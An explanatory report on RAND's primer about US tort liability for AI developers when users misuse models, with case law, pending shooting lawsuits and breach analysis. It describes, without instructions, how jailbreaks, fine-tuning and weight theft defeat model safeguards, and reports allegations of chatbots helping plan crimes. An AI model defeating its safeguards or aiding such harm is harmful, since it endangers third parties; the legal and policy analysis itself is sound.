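# RAND's analysis of US tort liability for AI harms after user misuse

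## What does the RAND report ask, and what law does it apply?

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. In August 2024, RAND, a US policy research organisation, published *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 65-page primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey. It examines when US tort law requires an AI developer to pay for large-scale harm that its model inflicts, or that somebody uses the model to inflict. The second case is harder because the harm results from the actions of a person the developer has never met, who may have worked to defeat the developer's precautions.

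A legal blog post, barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024), reprints the report's key findings. According to these findings, developers face considerable exposure to liability under existing law, especially if they skip rigorous safety procedures. Taking care lowers that exposure because it makes harm less likely and, if harm occurs anyway, makes a court less likely to find the developer at fault. The three authors are much less sure about misuse. Most American courts will hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's harmful act if that act was reasonably foreseeable, but some may refuse such claims even then, and the authors would not be surprised if states split. They also suggest that legislators clarify the rules, since the present uncertainty could make some developers too cautious while others ignore the risk.

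Ramakrishnan is a professor at Yale Law School and one of two Reporters, the scholars who lead the drafting, for the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project to write principles that courts and legislatures can use. The institute is best known for its Restatements, summaries of US common law that courts often follow but don't have to. The RAND primer is for developers, policymakers and others without legal training. It reviews the technology and tort law in general, then turns to negligence, the tort of causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The negligence chapter includes a section of about four pages on third-party misuse. Later chapters cover products liability, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, public nuisance (interference with rights that the public shares), and the defences a developer might draw from the First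 Amendment or from Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from suits over what their users post.

The findings are forecasts. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, published three months before the primer, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) found little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. Mark Geistfeld, the other Reporter, likewise said when the American Law Institute announced its project in 2024 that there were too few cases to restate. The conclusion that developers face "considerable exposure" therefore rests on an interpretation of how courts have treated other industries, and there were not yet enough verdicts to test it.

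### Law that applies without a new statute

Judges make most tort law case by case. It applies without any legislation, though a legislature can change the result by statute. The general duty to take reasonable care covers harm to other people's bodies and property, and it does not depend on a contract. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. A hospital can therefore sue an AI developer even if it has never bought anything from one.

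Ramakrishnan contributed to both of those 2024 works, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem. But Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay that is sceptical of tort liability for AI, also supports the point about default coverage. It calls tort liability "an ambient legal phenomenon", present unless a law says otherwise, and adds that no law protects software in general. California's Assembly Bill 316, which became law in 2025, adjusts this default by stopping defendants from pleading that an AI system acted on its own. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a defendant may still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, which are the arguments a developer would want to make after a user's crime.

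Two years after the primer, Ramakrishnan wrote in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly covers AI developers. Products liability (special rules for harm caused by defective products) might also cover them, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, is even more doubtful.

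### How a model reaches its users

A few technical terms matter to the legal argument. A model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring for suspicious use, or limiting who gets access. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a model behaves, which a developer can use to add safeguards and someone else can use to remove them.

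In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights, and people use the model through a website or an API, which lets other software send it requests. The developer can watch for abuse, cut off a user and correct the model after release, although Ramakrishnan calls these protections "decidedly imperfect". In an open-weight release (often called open-source), the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can copy, run and modify the model. The developer cannot recall the copies, and anyone with the weights and modest technical skill can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. RAND's primer also describes a middle option, structured access, in which different users get different levels of access. For example, trusted researchers might receive the weights while the public gets only the API.

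### A hospital sues

Suppose a user of a closed model gets past its refusals and uses it to help with a cyberattack on a hospital. The attack ruins networked equipment, and a patient whose treatment stops halfway suffers a lasting injury. The attacker has disappeared or has no money, so the hospital and the patient sue the developer.

Plaintiffs must prove each element of negligence by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning it is more likely true than not. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists the elements as duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury, and notes that states vary in how they word and apply them.

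The judge decides whether the developer owed a duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards someone. In most negligence suits nobody disputes this duty, because modern courts recognise a broad duty not to create unreasonable risks to others, but this developer would. Courts have sometimes held that a person has no duty to prevent a third party from doing harm, with exceptions for a defendant who has custody of the wrongdoer or who actively enhanced the danger. The developer would argue that it was a bystander to the user's crime, and the hospital would reply that the model's help enhanced the danger. If the judge sides with the developer, the case ends before a jury hears it, and the same reasoning bars every other claim of that type. Judges have used this power to protect ordinary commerce. For example, according to a Restatement comment that Ramakrishnan quotes, car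 dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid licences, even though some bad driving by buyers is foreseeable.

Breach is a failure to take the care that the duty requires, and the jury usually decides whether it occurred. A successful jailbreak does not by itself prove breach, since users can also defeat a careful company's safeguards. The hospital must identify a precaution the developer failed to take, perhaps a form of monitoring that its competitors used, because courts give weight to industry custom. Choi describes the test as objective. A developer is not excused by its ignorance of a common technique, but it does not have to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. Lay jurors, after hearing experts from both sides, must decide how much protection was enough in the wide range of cases between those two limits.

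The hospital must next show factual cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. This is often easy to show in a driverless car crash. In a misuse case, the developer has two good replies, that the attacker had the skill or another tool to do the same damage anyway, and that the missing precaution would have failed too. A jury normally decides these questions of fact, though a judge can rule for the developer if the evidence leaves nothing to decide. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example much like the hospital's, in which a bad actor uses a poorly protected system to develop a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think liability is plausible, but they stipulate that the bad actor could not have developed the worm without the system, or if it had had reasonably effective safeguards. A real plaintiff would have to prove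 that, and might struggle even to learn that the attacker had used AI or which developer's system it was.

Proximate cause requires that the harm be closely enough related to the risk that made the conduct careless. A later act, such as a third party's crime, can break that link, and a court then calls it a superseding cause. The developer would contest proximate cause as hard as it contested duty, because both let it argue that the attacker alone is responsible. The jury usually decides the question, unless the judge concludes that reasonable jurors could reach only one answer. Choi expects developers to argue that they could not foresee users who hijack a system with malicious prompts, but observes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable. He thinks the developer's argument is stronger when a third party has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently from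 the original. The hospital would therefore have a better case if the attacker jailbroke the developer's own hosted model than if the attacker used a copy that someone had altered.

The last element, injury, is easy for the hospital to prove here. Bodily harm and property damage are the standard kinds, and lost income also counts when it results from them. The claim would be harder if the attack had only frozen the billing system for a week. Courts often dismiss claims for pure economic loss, meaning lost money without physical damage, because they fear unlimited liability. A minority allow such claims when they can limit the loss in some identifiable way. Many cyberattacks cause pure economic loss, so some victims of misuse would fail to prove injury even if the court found the safeguards inadequate.

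If the plaintiffs prove all of this, they receive compensatory damages, which Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains as a sum meant to make them whole. They also receive punitive damages if the defendant's conduct was egregious. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that knew of a highly significant risk and released its model anyway might well have to pay punitive damages.

### The same attack in many states

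An attack on hospitals across the country could expose an AI developer to lawsuits under many states' laws, whereas an attack on a single hospital would lead to one lawsuit, probably under one state's law. Each state has its own body of tort law, alongside a smaller body of federal tort law. Courts decide which state's law governs a claim using choice-of-law rules, which depend partly on where the harm occurred. A judge in one state might rule that the developer owed no duty while a judge in another lets a jury hear the same facts, so winning the first case would not end the others. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey compare this with guns, where states already differ on who is liable for enabling misuse. According to the findings as barnoldlaw reprints them, a careless developer faces "a series of complex and costly legal battles".

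Those costs encourage settlement. A developer or its insurer, even one with a decent case, may prefer to pay a large sum before any verdict rather than gamble on juries in several states. Ramakrishnan cites a January 2026 news report that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle five early chatbot cases over harm to teenagers, filed in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. Judges make tort law by deciding cases, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable claims settle before judgment, so the legal doubts that lead developers to settle can last for years.

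After a large enough disaster, a developer may be unable to pay even a settlement. Ramakrishnan considers a hypothetical developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. Victims could collect at most one-fortieth of their losses from the company, and less after other creditors took their share. The threat of a lawsuit would also be a weaker deterrent, because the developer would pay nothing for harm beyond the first $5 billion. van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes reduce liability when its scale seems unfair or impossible to bound, which would further reduce what victims receive. The RAND report lists the limit set by a developer's assets among the problems that tort law cannot easily fix by itself, and suggests legislation, such as minimum safety requirements for the most dangerous kinds of AI development.

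## When does a user's misuse end the developer's liability?

American courts once tended to treat a deliberate crime as the sole legal cause of the harm it did, so a person whose carelessness had made the crime possible was not liable. According to RAND's analysis, by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, most courts now ask instead whether the misuse was reasonably foreseeable, though some may refuse to impose liability even if it was. Misuse is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred. The findings, as reprinted by barnoldlaw, call foreseeability a "pliable concept" and add that some courts in practice impose liability only if the misbehaviour was "readily or especially foreseeable".

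California has used the stricter standard for landlords. In *Ann M. v. Pacific Plaza Shopping Center* (1993), an attacker had raped a shop employee, who sued the shopping centre for failing to hire security guards. The California Supreme Court held that, because guards are expensive, a landlord must hire them only if violent crime is highly foreseeable, which a plaintiff could rarely prove without earlier, similar incidents on the premises. If a court treated AI developers the same way, the first victims of a new kind of misuse would usually lose, and later victims could use the first incident as evidence.

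### Two ways to lose the same case

Under section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm, a person can be negligent because their conduct foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's misconduct. For example, a locksmith who gives a stranger a copy of a customer's house key can't escape blame just because a burglar committed the theft.

Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct negligent. In the usual example, a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. He was careless because she might shoot someone, so he isn't liable for the broken toe. Section 34 applies the same test when another person's act also contributed to the harm. If a precaution was needed because of the danger of a crime, and that crime then happens, the crime falls within the risk and is not a superseding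 cause.

This helps the hospital in the earlier example. Suppose the jury finds that the developer should have monitored its model for signs of hacking. Monitoring was needed because users might attack somebody's network, and a user did. It would be odd to find the developer careless for ignoring that danger and then excuse it because the danger came about. The developer would have a better defence if its only proven failure was to skip tests for dangerous chemistry advice, since a cyberattack is not the risk that made skipping those tests careless.

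But the hospital's case might never reach a jury. In exceptional cases, Section 7 of the same Restatement lets a judge rule that a whole class of defendants owes no duty, provided the judge states reasons of principle or policy. The rule protecting car dealers comes from comment h to section 19, which discusses sellers of cars and guns. A judge could similarly reason that a general-purpose model has a vast number of lawful users, that its developer cannot investigate each of them, and that courts should leave the problem to legislators. A different judge might accept that developers owe a duty but find this attack so bizarre that no reasonable jury could call it foreseeable. Either ruling would defeat the hospital's claim, but only the no-duty ruling would also bar similar claims by later victims.

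Many courts consider foreseeability at both stages, which makes their decisions hard to predict. The Restatement's drafters wanted judges to leave foreseeability out of the duty question, because it depends on the facts of each case and juries decide facts. The supreme courts of Arizona and Iowa adopted that position in 2007 and 2009. Abungu (2026), in the *Journal of Tort Law*, proposes something similar for AI. Courts would decide duty using clear categories that favour plaintiffs instead of fact-heavy inquiries, and would examine foreseeability in detail when they consider breach and proximate cause. More victims would reach a jury, but developers could still win there, which Abungu wants so that liability doesn't spread too far.

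### Guns

RAND's analysis compares AI misuse to gun misuse, over which courts have split. Two well-known decisions illustrate the split, though they conflict less than they first appear to.

In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), relatives of people killed with handguns, and one survivor, sued the manufacturers for distributing guns so carelessly that criminals could easily get them. A federal jury found several manufacturers liable. The federal appeals court then asked New York's highest court whether the manufacturers owed the plaintiffs a duty of care under state law, and the New York judges unanimously said they did not. "Foreseeability, alone, does not define duty", they wrote. They were concerned about the large number of potential plaintiffs, and they thought manufacturers were too remote from the shootings, because a gun typically passed through a distributor, a dealer and perhaps several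 illegal owners first. The plaintiffs also hadn't shown that different marketing would have kept guns away from the shooters.

Two years later, in *City of Gary v. Smith & Wesson* (2003), the Indiana Supreme Court allowed a city to sue gun manufacturers and dealers for negligence and public nuisance. Gary alleged that the defendants knew some dealers were selling to "straw purchasers", people who buy guns for those who can't legally own them. Undercover police had made such purchases. The court had to assume that these allegations were true, since the defendants were seeking dismissal before any evidence was heard. The New York court had a full trial record, and complained that the plaintiffs had not identified the dealers responsible. The outcomes therefore differ partly because of the evidence and the stage of each case, and a New York court might have been more receptive to allegations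 like Gary's.

AI developers would like to cite *Hamilton*, but the case's reasoning fits some of them better than others. A company that hosts a model receives the attacker's requests, sends back the answers, and can suspend the account. The gun manufacturers had no such contact with the murderers. A developer that has published its model's weights resembles them more closely, because strangers may copy and alter the model many times before one of them uses it in a crime. The concern about the number of plaintiffs applies to both kinds of developer, and it might persuade a court that fears millions of people could sue over a single widely used model.

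Congress largely stopped this line of cases in 2005 with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most lawsuits against gun manufacturers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The exceptions include suits against a seller that knowingly breaks a law on gun sales or marketing, or that supplies a gun to somebody it has reason to know is dangerous. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously applied the act to block Mexico's suit against American manufacturers. An Indiana appeals court had let the city of Gary's case continue under the exception for law-breaking, but in 2024 the state legislature passed a retroactive law to end it.

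Judges have therefore had little opportunity to develop the gun decisions for two decades. The act doesn't mention AI, so it doesn't protect AI developers. A developer may still argue that the act shows Congress recognised that it is unfair to make manufacturers pay for crimes. A plaintiff may answer that the gun industry would not have needed a statute if the common law already protected it, and that AI developers who want the same immunity should ask Congress for it.

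### Fertiliser

Two federal appeals courts considered mass-casualty attacks from the 1990s, and both ruled for the manufacturers. *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) arose from the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. The bombers had used ammonium nitrate, and the victims alleged that ICI had sold an explosive grade of it as ordinary fertiliser. The court held that the bombing was a superseding cause under Oklahoma law. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser manufacturers over the 1993 truck bombing, arguing that they could have used additives to make their products harder to detonate. The court found that the manufacturers owed no duty and that the terrorists' actions broke the chain of causation, the same two grounds on which the hospital might lose.

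The plaintiffs pointed to earlier fertiliser bombs, including one that killed a researcher at the University of Wisconsin in 1970. The judges thought these incidents were too few, or too distant, to make another attack foreseeable. This is a demanding standard, given that the Oklahoma City bombers bought their ammonium nitrate in 1994, the year after terrorists attacked the World Trade Center with a bomb made from a different fertiliser. If judges apply the same standard to AI, one highly publicised disaster may not make the next one legally foreseeable.

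These cases are probably the best precedents a developer has, but part of the reasoning in *Gaines-Tabb* could count against it. The court stressed that few people could find the right ingredients for such a bomb, mix them properly and set them off. A capable AI model can supply the missing expertise. A plaintiff who proved that a model had made an incompetent attacker competent would undermine the court's reason for thinking the crime unlikely. A company that hosts a model can also read the user's conversation, whereas fertiliser manufacturers had no way of learning what buyers did with a bag after the sale.

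### Is AI misuse foreseeable?

Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey offered two pieces of evidence in 2024 that misuse was foreseeable. People were actively debating the risks, and several leading developers were taking significant precautions against them. As evidence against foreseeability, they noted that many of the risks were new and had not yet materialised.

A developer's own precautions are stronger evidence that it could foresee a misuse than public debate is. People have predicted many harms from AI, some of which may never occur, and a court won't treat every published warning as notice. A company that trains its model to refuse requests for malware, however, has evidently thought about users who want malware. A competitor that takes no precautions will also struggle to argue that nobody in the industry could have anticipated a danger its rivals were already protecting people against.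 But careful companies produce more of this evidence than careless ones, which may discourage them from looking for risks.

The novelty argument is much weaker now, at least for cybercrime. Ramakrishnan cites an April 2025 report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, on malicious uses it had detected. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to extort them. That November it said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 targets, with the AI doing most of the work. The hospital's lawsuit is now much less hypothetical than when RAND published its primer. Developers have also advertised capabilities that are useful for hacking. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that a new model had found thousands of serious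 vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. A company that announces this will struggle to argue later that it couldn't have foreseen hacking.

Legislators have started to assume that these risks are foreseeable too. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, the legislature found that public safety depends partly on developers taking care in proportion to "the scale of the foreseeable risks". This makes it less believable for a developer to claim that it couldn't have foreseen such risks in general, though it doesn't settle whether any particular crime was foreseeable.

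The record of AI misuse in violent crime is shorter. On New Year's Day 2025, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, about explosives. By November 2026, a new lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had written a "personalized plan" to help a North Carolina woman murder her husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Even an unproven allegation may put a developer on notice to investigate, and a plaintiff in a later case could ask what the company did after hearing about it.

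Developers can still argue that the largest disasters, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, were too novel to foresee. A plaintiff would have no past case to cite, but could point to the developers' own tests for dangerous biological knowledge. A court asks what the developer should have anticipated when it released or monitored the model, so a plaintiff cannot rely on incidents that happened afterwards. The extortion of hospitals in the summer of 2025 is useful evidence about a model released in 2026, but not about one released in 2023 unless the developer was still hosting the older model and could have added monitoring.

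How broadly a court describes the harm may matter more than any of these incidents. In 2025 it was foreseeable that someone would use a popular chatbot while planning a violent crime, but not who would do so or when. Courts generally require only that the kind of harm be foreseeable, but they have no formula for how broadly to define that kind, and each side will choose the description that helps its case.

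### The Florida State University lawsuit

The argument about description is now before a federal court in Florida. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued the accused gunman, a student named Phoenix Ikner, for battery and wrongful death, and OpenAI for negligence, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. She alleges that Ikner asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to the Associated Press report in PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT helped Ikner plan the attack.

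In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida law is more favourable to OpenAI on warnings than on foreseeability.

The claim that OpenAI could not have known what the gunman, Ikner, was planning defines the harm narrowly. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court held that a defendant owes a duty if its conduct creates a general "zone of risk" to others. The details of the injury matter later, in deciding proximate cause, and even then a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how the harm would occur. OpenAI's ignorance of Ikner's plan is therefore a weak reason for finding no duty under *McCain*, though it might help the company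 persuade a jury on proximate cause.

OpenAI has a stronger argument that it had no duty to warn, since courts seldom require anyone to prevent someone else's crime. California's Supreme Court made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), holding that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A Florida appeals court refused to adopt that rule in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). If a psychiatrist in Florida had no common-law duty to warn about a dangerous patient, it is hard to see why a chatbot company should have a duty to warn the public.

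Joshi's better argument is that OpenAI was not a bystander, because its own product gave Ikner information he wanted. She could cite *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), in which the Florida Supreme Court allowed a woman to recover from a shop that had sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot her. But K-Mart had a clerk who could see the buyer's condition. Thousands of people might innocently ask when a student union is busy, so much depends on what else Ikner typed and whether a reasonable monitoring system would have flagged it. Joshi must also prove factual cause, but Ikner was a student and could have learned when the union was crowded by going there.

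The closest Florida ruling on AI partly favours her. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed Megan Garcia to sue Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide, finding that she had properly alleged a duty to reduce the risk of harm or take adequate precautions, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. But Garcia's son was the user, so the judge did not have to consider a user's crime against a stranger. The case later settled.

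By October Joshi had responded to a separate defence, arguing that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. News outlets had reported no ruling on the motion to dismiss by early December 2026. *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) reports that a survivor of the shooting, Reese Gourley, has brought her own federal suit. In deciding either case, a federal court would be predicting Florida law, and Florida's own courts could later disagree.

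OpenAI will find it harder to claim it didn't know of the danger in the lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight victims in February 2026. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that OpenAI's staff flagged the shooter's conversations as dangerous and recommended telling the police, but that the company's leaders refused. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over the shooting by early September.

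If the province's allegation is true, even a court that demands special foreseeability could find that the shooting was foreseeable enough. The plaintiffs would still have to show that OpenAI had a duty to act on what it knew. They have sued in federal court in California, the state where *Tarasoff* was decided, but that decision relied on the special relationship between therapist and patient. The court may also have to decide first whether California or British Columbia law applies. In December a federal judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT records with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The records should help show how specific the threats were and whether reporting them would have given the police enough to act on.

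## Does it matter which safeguards were in place and how they were bypassed?

To hold a developer liable for an attack it foresaw, the hospital must also prove breach, which depends on what the developer could have done about the danger and how much that would have cost.

Lawyers often explain breach with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner was careless if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Most precautions only reduce a risk, so the useful comparison is between the burden of the precaution and the expected harm it would prevent.

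Suppose a $2 million monitoring system would cut the chance of a $1 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm to other people would fall from $10 million to $5 million, so a developer that refused to buy the system would be careless. If a further system cost $4 million and cut the chance from 0.5% to 0.3%, it would reduce expected harm by only $2 million. The developer could reasonably do without it, even though some danger would remain.

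Ramakrishnan gives a larger example, a hypothetical catastrophe that causes $200 billion in harm. A $10 million safety programme cuts its probability from 2% to 1%, a $50 million programme cuts it to 0.5%, and a $200 million programme cuts it to 0.1%. Moving from the $50 million programme to the $200 million one prevents $800 million in expected harm for an extra $150 million, so the most expensive programme is justified under Hand's formula. But this developer has only $5 billion to lose. If it buys the cheapest programme and would always be held liable after a catastrophe, its expected cost is $10 million plus 1% of $5 billion, or $60 million. It would save money by buying the $50 million programme instead if that satisfied a court. Ramakrishnan uses the example to show that negligence law encourages better precautions, but this developer would have no financial reason to buy the $200 million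 programme, which costs more than the $60 million it expects to lose with the cheapest one.

Nobody has reliable figures like these for a real model. Large AI disasters are too rare to give a base rate, and a developer's tests measure what a model can do, not how many people will try to misuse it. Ramakrishnan adds that people may discover the most effective ways to elicit a model's abilities only after its release. The loss could range from a week of missed billing to a patient's life. Even the burden is hard to estimate, because a safeguard that blocks an attacker may also block a security engineer who needs the same code for legitimate work.

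Jurors don't usually have to do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Expert witnesses may argue about probabilities, but jurors can more easily ask what other developers were doing.

### What other developers do

RAND's analysis gives industry custom a lot of weight. According to the findings reprinted by barnoldlaw, if most or many companies take a precaution, courts will typically regard a failure to take it as strong evidence of negligence. A developer can reduce this risk by doing something comparably rigorous instead. The findings name these practices:

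- red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) and testing for dangerous capabilities
- fine-tuning to limit unsafe behaviour
- monitoring and moderating the use of hosted models
- strong security for model weights
- reasonably robust safeguards against misuse
- release methods that make it less likely that other people will remove the safeguards

The findings also suggest that careful companies can raise the legal standard for their competitors by publicising new safety procedures and getting industry bodies to adopt them. But in August 2026, two years after the primer, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* still described norms of reasonable AI safety practice as emerging. A plaintiff may therefore find that experts disagree about what is customary.

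Custom is also a poor guide if the whole industry is careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. With working radios, the tugs would have received weather warnings, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Hand held the owners liable anyway, reasoning that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an available device. Choi likewise says that following industry standards isn't enough if the whole industry takes too little care.

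Noema is more pessimistic about plaintiffs' chances. It predicts that a developer that does the standard fine-tuning, red-teaming and evaluations is unlikely to be liable if somebody jailbreaks its model to run a huge internet scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards probably wouldn't hold. That forecast is plausible if no developer knew how to stop the scam, but less convincing if the engineers had proposed an affordable fix and the company rejected it, because the plaintiff could then point to a specific precaution the company failed to take.

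The prediction would be more likely to hold if courts treated AI developers like doctors. Doctors generally meet their duty of care by following an established practice in their field, even if only a minority of their colleagues follow it. Choi thinks this standard may suit AI better because methods are changing quickly and experts disagree. Developers could still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices, but a victim could no longer win by showing that the entire industry should have done better, as the barge owners did in *The T.J. Hooper*.

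### Four routes to misuse

How much a developer could have done depends heavily on how the attacker got a model without working safeguards.

| Route | Could the developer foresee it? | Could it prevent it? | Could it correct it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Yes | Partly, through trained refusals, monitoring and identity checks | Yes, by suspending the user and improving the safeguards |
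| Fine-tuning through the developer's own service | Yes | Partly, by watching for attempts to remove safeguards | Yes, by withdrawing the altered model |
| Modification of open weights | Yes | Only by limiting the model's abilities or withholding the weights | No |
| Theft of weights | Yes, if the model is valuable or dangerous | Partly, through security and staff vetting | No, once the thief has a copy |

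The best public evidence on hosted models comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests them. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the institute said it had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, but that the best-protected models required longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of harmful request. In one comparison, its experts took about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in a model released six months later.

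These results could help both plaintiffs and developers. If every system has vulnerabilities, a successful jailbreak is weak evidence of carelessness. The law professor Anat Lior told Axios that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from the incident itself, but a jailbreak victim will usually need more evidence. But the difference between ten minutes and seven hours shows that much better protection was possible. A plaintiff could cite this difference against a developer whose new model still fails within minutes, but less easily against one whose model came out before anyone had shown that the better methods worked.

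Fine-tuning through a developer's own service gives the developer more warning, because the customer has to submit training data and the developer runs the altered model on its own computers. Ramakrishnan, citing RAND's primer, notes that this kind of fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, and that the company can suspend access only if it notices. Not every company has the staff or tools to notice. A court might reasonably say that a company that can't monitor a fine-tuning service shouldn't offer one for a dangerous model.

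Developers can't monitor how people use a model with open weights, and researchers haven't yet found a way to make safeguards reliably resist the fine-tuning that RAND's primer warns about. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume that some users will run the model without any refusals. If the model would be too dangerous in that form, publishing the weights may itself breach the developer's duty. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. An AI model is a harder case because most of its users benefit. Published weights also let independent researchers study a model's safety and help defenders find flaws in their own software, and a jury could count those benefits in the developer's favour.

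Courts may not accept theft as an excuse, even though the developer never chose to give the thief anything. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the family of a man killed by the anthrax letters of 2001 argued that a laboratory had failed to secure its samples. The Florida Supreme Court held that those who keep such material owe a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. Ramakrishnan thinks courts will often apply the same reasoning to a dangerous model if the harm was severe and highly foreseeable. A developer with weak security could then owe a duty to people harmed with its stolen model, while a developer that deliberately published similar weights might persuade a judge that it owed none.

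### Removed machine guards

Courts have already dealt with bypassed safeguards in factories and shops. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a teenage worker caught his hand in a plastic-moulding machine. The manufacturer had fitted a safety gate that stopped the machine when opened, but his employer had cut a hole in the gate to speed up production. New York's highest court ruled for the manufacturer, despite evidence that the manufacturer knew about the practice. The court said a manufacturer need not design a product that is "impossible to abuse or one whose safety features may not be circumvented". It also said foreseeability did not decide the case when someone other than the manufacturer had deliberately bypassed a safety feature.

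The same court limited that rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). A 17-year-old grocery worker lost his hand and part of his forearm in a meat grinder after the shop had removed its guard. Hobart knew that buyers were removing the guards, but this grinder carried no warning against using it without one. The court held that an alteration that defeats a design claim doesn't necessarily defeat a claim for failure to warn. A warning is much cheaper than a tamper-proof machine, and the manufacturer is well placed to learn how buyers alter its products. The jury in Liriano's federal case assigned 5% of the blame to Hobart and 95% to the shop.

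A developer that publishes model weights could rely on *Robinson* in its defense. Like the moulding machine, the model left its maker's control with working safeguards, and somebody else deliberately removed them. But New York makes an exception for products that the manufacturer purposely designed to work without a safety feature, and a plaintiff could argue that this exception covers a developer that advertises how easily users can modify its model. Courts in other states may be less favorable to manufacturers. New Jersey's Supreme Court held in *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984) that a foreseeable alteration doesn't automatically excuse the manufacturer.

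The comparison with the moulding machine is much weaker for hosted models. A jailbreak doesn't alter the model, and both jailbroken models and those fine-tuned through the developer's service stay on the developer's computers. An AI company can therefore suspend an account the same day it learns of misuse, whereas the machine's makers couldn't switch it off remotely when they learned about the hole in the gate.

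*Liriano* also helps AI victims less when someone removes a safeguard on purpose. A warning could stop a careless business from fine-tuning away a safeguard by accident, but it won't stop a criminal who wants it gone. Warning the attacker would not help the hospital, but the hospital might benefit from *Liriano* if the developer had discovered a serious vulnerability and failed to tell the organisations at risk. That would extend the case well beyond the buyers and users of a machine.

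### Simple and sophisticated jailbreaks

A court could also excuse a developer only if the jailbreak was sophisticated. This fits Hand's formula fairly well, because blocking a crude attack usually costs little, while stopping a team of experts who work for weeks may be impossible at any reasonable cost. The rule would also give developers a reason to fix simple weaknesses first.

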